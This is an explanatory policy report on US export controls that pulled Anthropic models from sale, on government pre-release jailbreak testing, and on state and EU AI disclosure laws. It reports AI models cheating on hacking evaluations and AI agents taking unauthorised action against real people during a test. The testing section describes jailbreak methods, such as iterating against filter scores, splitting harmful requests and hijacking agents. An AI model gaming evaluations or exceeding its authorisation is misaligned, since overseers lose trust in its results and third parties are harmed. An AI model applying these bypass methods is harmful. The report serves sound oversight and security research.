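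An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, and courts seldom decide a case that quickly. A developer therefore can't rely on the courts to keep its product on sale, even if the order is unlawful. Other checks were weak too. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. Members of Congress had to ask the department in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), how it distinguished Anthropic's models from other advanced ones.

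Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government helped attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch to look for weaknesses. It also reports that, after the controls, CAISI's researchers judged both the original and the improved safeguards to be extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and it had a testing agreement with Anthropic when another part of the department took the company's models off the market.

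The administration has a different account of Anthropic's cooperation. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If the official is right, Anthropic lost its best products within hours of failing to satisfy a request; otherwise, it lost them despite months of cooperation. Either account would worry a developer deciding whether it can safely refuse a request.

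OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies because the government had asked it to, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have thought the distinction made little difference. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

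| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials used | Export-control letter | Request |
| Legal penalty for refusing | Yes | None |
| Stage | Already released | About to be released |
| Who had access | Nobody at first; from 26 June, approved organisations could use Mythos 5 | Around 20 companies |
| Length of restriction | 18 days | 13 days |
| How it ended | Anthropic made commitments; Commerce can reimpose the controls | Officials cleared a public release |

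It's hard to know how much the threat of an order influenced OpenAI. The controls on Anthropic were still in force when OpenAI agreed to the limited release, and OpenAI must have known about them. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic letter (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer. It probably would have cooperated in some form without the threat, but the threat may explain why it accepted such strict terms.

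Some of Anthropic's cooperation is now clearly a condition of doing business. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lifted the controls after the company promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered access to its frontier models before release and computing power for joint research. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments, whose exact terms are secret. The letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and provides for no hearing or appeal.

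Several critics call the result de facto licensing. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, predicted in June, too pessimistically, that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard to apply. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, more than three weeks before the framework was finished, and OpenAI released it the next day, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. The evidence better supports the essay's other complaint, that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 was below its own critical threshold for hacking, and officials didn't publicly explain why they restricted it or what changed their minds.

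### Is voluntary access worth having?

One clear advantage of voluntary access is that it can start quickly. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours a proposal for developers to show CAISI any model with new kinds of abilities a few weeks before release. Officials could then warn whoever was at risk, and Congress wouldn't have to pass a law. The record supports this argument. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months and ended without a final rule, while CAISI and its predecessor completed dozens of evaluations under voluntary agreements.

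Agreements are also easier to change than laws. If models become dangerous in some new way, CAISI and the developers can add a test without waiting for an amendment. Some of what CAISI receives, such as models without safeguards, would be hard to specify in a statute. A company forced to hand over a model might also do no more than the law required.

When Microsoft signed its agreement, the company's Natasha Crampton defended testing as "essential to building trust and confidence" (Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). That argument is now weaker. Developers have most reason to be candid with testers who can't punish them for what they reveal. CAISI can't punish them itself, but it belongs to the department that shut down Fable 5. A developer with an embarrassing test result now has to consider whether sharing it could cost weeks of sales.

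Another problem with secrecy is that it favours companies that already have good contacts in Washington. Companies that officials briefed can plan for a review, while Semafor found concern in the industry that others wouldn't opt in because they knew too little about the framework. This is particularly bad for open-weight models, because testing before release is the only chance to stop a dangerous one. Officials left out many open-weight developers.

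Officials who don't publish their criteria can also treat friends and enemies differently. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the liberal Center for American Progress imagines the government accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. There's no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't detect it if the list of partners stayed secret. The James Madison Institute fears the same kind of abuse from compulsory review, which it calls a "choke point" that a future administration would exploit. The June controls suggest that this danger exists even without a licensing law, since officials can use laws written for other purposes as a choke point.

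Foreign users have even less say. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". That power gives them a reason to want European models, which CAISI would have no agreement to test.

Some of these problems have little to do with whether access is voluntary. The administration could publish the review timetable, name the trusted partners, and give reasons for each delay while keeping its hacking tests classified. It could also let developers appeal a restriction to someone outside the Commerce Department. The Atlantic Council recommends starting with executive measures like these, but warns that the next administration could easily undo them, as happened with Biden's order. Anthropic, despite its experience in June, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases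 under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Under such a law, a developer would at least know before launch what could get its model withdrawn.

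## Has government testing of unreleased models made them more secure?

Voluntary access improves security only if testers find weaknesses and developers fix them. Both have happened in several published cases. It's much harder to tell how much more secure the models became, because nearly all the accounts come from the developers or the testers. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still defeating the safeguards of OpenAI's newest model within hours.

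### What testers receive

When a request fails, someone with an ordinary account usually can't tell whether the model's training or a separate filter stopped it, and the developer may ban them for trying. Government testers had far more access in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

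| What testers receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Try the attacks that any customer could try |
| Early versions of the safeguards | Find weaknesses before release, then attack the repaired version |
| A model with its safeguards reduced or removed | Measure what it can do; build an attack on the bare model and adapt it to each added safeguard |
| Safeguard designs, content rules and known flaws | Go straight to the likely weak points |
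| A filter's scores, or the written reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations | See how close a failed attack came |
| An account that the developer won't ban | Keep going after attempts that would get a customer banned |
| Months of regular contact | Find flaws that take detailed knowledge of the system |

The scores show testers whether they are getting closer to bypassing a filter. Suppose a filter blocks every request that it scores above 0.9. If rewording a request lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.93, a tester who sees the scores knows to keep rewording it in the same way, while a customer sees only two refusals.

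OpenAI points out that real attackers don't have these advantages, so they would have a much harder time finding some of the flaws AISI found. If a government expert needs six hours to break a safeguard, a criminal of equal skill would probably need longer.

### The 2025 tests

The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent itself. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

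This is the only one of the 2025 cases with both a success rate and a repair time. It's also unusual, because CAISI found the flaws after release, so early access helped only indirectly, and because the attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which are generally easier to fix than jailbreaks.

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse is a better example of testing before release. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked prototype safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its filters, and others led it to close gaps that let harmful material enter or leave unchecked. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Developing a new universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably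 have banned a real attacker before they finished. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to fix these flaws.

Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past early versions with misleading labels and with harmful requests broken into harmless-looking pieces. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In response to another universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that one attack. That may be the most valuable result of the 2025 work, since a redesign can stop attacks nobody has tried yet. But Anthropic doesn't report how many flaws the testers found, which ones they found before release, or how long the repairs took.

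### The 2026 tests

In spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that the jailbreak took six hours of expert work, and that a configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking OpenAI's fix.

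The next model did no better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, that didn't seem to make the model less capable. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before the launch in July, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

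Later that month, FAR.AI had much less success against the same model. It tried 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, or for Anthropic's Fable 5, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200 (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026)). AISI may have succeeded because it had deeper access or used newer techniques. OpenAI's repairs after the AISI tests may also have worked, at least against known methods.

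Testing before release can also miss weaknesses. Both governments had tested Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon's researchers got around them. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because it only unlocked routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. The administration took it more seriously. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's chief executive of refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

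### Are safeguards getting harder to defeat?

The most quoted evidence of progress comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and still the latest edition as of late November 2026. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

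The increase is probably real, but it comes from only two systems and is weak evidence about models in general. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known technique and had to invent a new one for the second, so the gap depends partly on what other people had already published. Biology is also one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, compares five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

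The 2026 results don't continue the upward trend, though they concern hacking and so aren't directly comparable. Attackers are improving too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such a tool halves the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak, safeguards that have become twice as strong will look no better than before.

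OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement and doesn't mention government testing. Comparisons like this can also overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse.

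### What the published cases leave out

CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, which is good evidence that developers give it access and that it can finish the work. But that number includes tests done after release, and it doesn't show how many flaws were found or fixed. An evaluation may also measure only how well a model can hack, which is useful to know but doesn't make the model more secure. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, referred readers to the two companies' own blog posts for the concrete improvements that came out of CAISI's 2025 work.

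Testers could overestimate what a model can do if they don't notice it cheating. AISI found that all five models it checked for cheating broke the rules in some of its hacking tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which 2025 findings to publish, and both chose ones they had dealt with. The institutes also choose which results to publish. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported in January 2026 that AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, although it had studied more than 30 systems. AISI has since published several more, including its tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. People outside the companies and institutes can't tell whether the unpublished tests went better or worse than the published ones.

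There is also no comparison group. OpenAI had four private organisations test GPT-5.6 for over a month, and used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The private testers, like AISI, could see the monitor's reasoning and the filter's labels. They may have found many of the same flaws, in which case the government's testing added little.

FAR.AI's results allow a rough comparison between companies. The two models that withstood its attacks came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had testing agreements with the US government since 2024. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at a cost of about $58, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for $278. xAI's and Google's agreements with CAISI date only from May 2026, though Google had worked with AISI before 2026. Government testing may not explain the difference, because companies that spend heavily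 on safeguards may also be the ones most willing to have them tested.

The published accounts contain little about drawbacks. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and the company admits that they also hinder harmless users. Testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests.

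### What a stronger study would measure

A better study would start by counting the flaws that only the government found. Suppose that government testers and the developer's own team attack the same version of a model without sharing their findings. If the government finds 12 serious flaws, the developer finds 20, and six are on both lists, then the government has found six flaws that the developer missed.

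The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. The developer found half of the government's 12 flaws, so the 20 it found in all are probably about half of the total, which suggests a total of 40. The two teams found 26 between them, leaving about 14. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number of flaws is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The researchers would also have to decide when two similar jailbreaks count as one flaw.

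Some flaws matter much more than others, so the study would need a common measure of severity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum recently released a first version of such a measure for jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards. For each serious flaw, the developer could record the number of days from report to repair, whether the tester confirmed the fix, and how many more harmless requests the model refuses as a result.

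To find out whether the repairs last, testers would try the old jailbreaks and simple variants of them on the next model. OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, but its *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't break down the results by who had found them. The variants matter more, because AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had just blocked. A new team that hadn't seen the earlier reports could also attack the model before and after the repairs, with the same access and the same number of hours available each time. If the team needed five hours to find a jailbreak before the repairs and fifty after, that would be much better evidence than any company has published so far.

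### Is secrecy the price of deep access?

Testers can reply that developers would show them far less if they published more. Anthropic gave the institutes its safeguard designs and a list of known flaws, and it would be reckless to give these to anyone who might publish them. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and it avoids comparing named companies in its trends report. A developer that expected to be at the bottom of a government ranking might stop volunteering its models.

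This is a good reason to keep working jailbreaks and safeguard designs secret, but a weaker reason to withhold counts and dates, which would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI itself disclosed that AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, and said it would continue the testing.

Private testers face similar restrictions. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR still reported that the model cheated so often that METR's main measurement wasn't reliable, so testers who need approval can sometimes publish bad news. But readers can't know what OpenAI would have refused to approve. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing with developers, before each test, on which figures the tester will publish, such as the number of serious flaws, the hours needed to find them and the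 days taken to fix them. Developers then couldn't veto those figures after seeing the results.

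## Which disclosures do California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require?

Testing agreements bind only the developers that sign them, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish some information about their models and give officials more. The three American laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard because the leading developers do business in all three states. Of the three, only California's was in effect by early December 2026. The EU's rules cover more models and count more events as incidents.

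### Who has to comply with SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A company that only fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not seem to qualify, because the developer must itself have used that much computing power.

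Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models and have few duties under the law until its annual revenue passed that level. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's thresholds.

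The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act with no meaningful human oversight, either by launching a cyberattack or by doing what would make a person guilty of theft, extortion, assault or murder
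- evade the control of its developer or user

The words "no meaningful human oversight" seem to exclude, for example, an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step, however much damage the attack does. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

### What large developers must publish and file

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons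 for the change.

California requires developers covered by its law to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and since 2026 it can fine those that don't. Before then, a company that broke its own published safety policy mainly risked damage to its reputation.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. The basic report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this is enough, so companies that already published detailed cards probably had to change little.

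Developers have to publish these reports only when they release a model. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, for example to write code or do research, without publishing anything about it. For internal use, large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under the final version, the public sees neither the assessments nor the summaries.

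### Which accidents count

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. There are four kinds:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", meaning that one of the catastrophes defined above actually happens
3. "loss of control of a frontier model", if it kills or injures someone
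4. a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring

The fourth kind counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three apply only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe happens. If foreign spies copied the weights of a leading model and nobody noticed any harm, the developer wouldn't have to tell Cal OES, even though it could never recall the copy. Similarly, a model that broke into another company's systems would count only if someone was injured, the damage was catastrophic or the model had also deceived its developer. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that this is a high bar. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the restriction to incidents that actually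 cause harm among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal, which is on Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

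Cal OES keeps the incident reports confidential. Starting in January 2027, it must send the governor and legislature an annual report that combines the details of the incidents and omits the companies' names. If only five or six companies are large enough to have serious incidents, concealing their identities may require leaving out most of the useful information.

The full statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. That is 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer. An earlier version had a maximum of $10 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no fine under it if they don't.

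### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

California's SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set up a state board to oversee frontier models and issue auditing standards. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report (Bommasani et al.) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and legislators based SB 53 on it.

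*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning for requiring disclosure. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for good evidence may allow harm to happen first. Developers have much of the evidence and expertise, so governments trust them to design their own precautions, require them to disclose what they did, and check their claims. What governments learn can then inform stricter laws.

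This is a sensible answer to the dilemma if the state can check, but SB 53 gives it few ways to do so. The law gives officials no right to test a model or inspect a company's records, and legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The state must rely mostly on whistleblower protections and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

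The whistleblower rules could be the most important part of the law, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published claim is false and is willing to say so. A developer can't punish staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general or federal authorities that they reasonably believe the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. A large developer must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its investigation. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, although an outside tester may be just as likely to notice a problem.

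Ziosi and co-authors accept that SB 53 shouldn't be California's last law on the subject. They want the state to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their support for the general approach is not entirely independent evidence for it, because Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the 2025 report. Another writer has since joined Cal OES, which receives the disclosures, and a third has joined Anthropic, which has to make them.

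### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely follows SB 53 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

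The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of incident as SB 53, so neither law counts the theft of weights as an incident if it causes no injury. The Act requires a similar framework and release report, but its framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. As in California, summaries of internal-use risks are due quarterly by default, but New York must agree to any other schedule.

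The largest difference between New York and California is the deadline for reporting incidents. New York requires a report within 72 hours of when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. If a developer has strong evidence on 1 March that someone died because of a stolen model, and confirms it on 8 March, its New York report is due on 4 March. Its California report is arguably not due until 23 March, if the developer "discovered" the incident only when it was sure. In practice, a company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to delay its California report.

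New York also created an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law, funded by large developers. Every two years, each large developer must file a statement that identifies its owners and names three people officials can contact. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day. The office can also consider requiring further reports and publications, including information about what happened after an incident. If the office used this power broadly, New York might fill some of the gaps in the incident definition without a new law. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

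New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these fines apply only to large developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) points out that the final law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Without these, New York's officials are arguably the worst placed of the three states to find out whether a framework describes what a company really does, though they should hear of an accident sooner than California's officials.

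Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law combines New York's penalties and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's whistleblower protections. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

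The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028. It sets no separate start date for release reports and incident reports, so those duties seem to begin when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. For the first year, large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though most will have one anyway because California requires it.

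From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The rules cover the whole process:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
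3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.
4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

An auditor could discover, for example, that a company promised to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons but skipped the test for one release. Neither California nor New York would learn this from the company's filings unless the company admitted it. But because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, a company whose framework promised very little could pass the audit easily.

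The developer also picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, which quotes him, reports that California's advisers suggested having state officials assign the auditors as one possible remedy.

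### California's 2026 audit laws

California took up audits again on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The bills' sponsors didn't want companies to be the only judges of their own products. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework".

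The bill AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. They can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at that company within the past 12 months. Each report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the audit's limitations.

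SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a second tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, that the state has vetted for their expertise. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the one possible benefit to a company of hiring them is that the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm caused by its model. Nobody yet knows how much weight a court would give the audit, so this may not persuade many companies to pay for one that could also document their failures.

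California may not have been the first state with a framework of this kind, despite that article's title. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts it as the third, after Connecticut and Virginia. The same article covers another September bill, SB 1119, which does require independent audits, but these are child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots that children use.

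On 18 September, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, Newsom signed an executive order to speed up the two audit laws. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked a panel of experts how the state should strengthen SB 53.

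### Precautions without a minimum

The most serious criticism of the state laws is that they require developers to describe their precautions but don't require the precautions to be effective. SB 53 makes a developer explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

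Aspen and Birch are two invented companies. In its framework, Aspen promises that two outside laboratories will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and that it won't release a model that fails. Birch says in its framework that senior staff will consider the risk and use their judgement. Both have described their approach, but if Aspen releases a model after only one laboratory has tested it, it has broken its framework and can be fined. Birch could release the same model with no outside tests and probably wouldn't be in breach. So Aspen's lawyers may well advise it to write a framework more like Birch's.

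However, customers and journalists can compare the two documents, and Aspen would have to publish its reasons if it weakened its promise. New York also requires detail, so a framework as vague as Birch's might be unlawful there. These pressures are probably strongest for companies that sell to banks and governments, and weakest for those that don't mind seeming reckless.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that nobody knows what the right minimum standard is. A test that was demanding in 2025 may be trivial for 2027 models, and a legislature can't rewrite the law every few months. It would be hard, for example, to define in a statute how much help with a weapon is too much. The argument is weaker for basic procedures, because a law could require some outside testing before release and leave the choice of tests to a body that can update them.

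California's experts recommended in November that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, in a report that UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) identifies as "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". Licensed verification organisations would turn these standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the checks would run throughout training, development and deployment.

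The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would be shorter than New York's, and requiring developers to report more types of incidents. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not binding, but legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

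### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum standard because it requires developers to take certain measures as well as describe them. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

Under Article 53, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. The main authority is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The provider must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform those businesses, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

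The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, and it applies whatever the company's revenue. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to protect the model adequately against theft and hacking, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

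The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, makes these vague phrases more specific. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

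A signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a safety framework, much as in California, and gives the AI Office access to it. By the time it puts the model on the EU market, it must also give the office a model report that describes the model, the risks the company identified, its tests and safeguards, any reports from outside evaluators, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The full report may come up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim version.

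The American release reports go straight to the public, whereas the model report goes first to officials, who can see much more detail. The public gets a summarised version only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so Birch could choose lenient ones, but it would have to justify them to the AI Office and carry out the evaluations that support its conclusion.

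Deadlines for incidents depend on the harm. The company must send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

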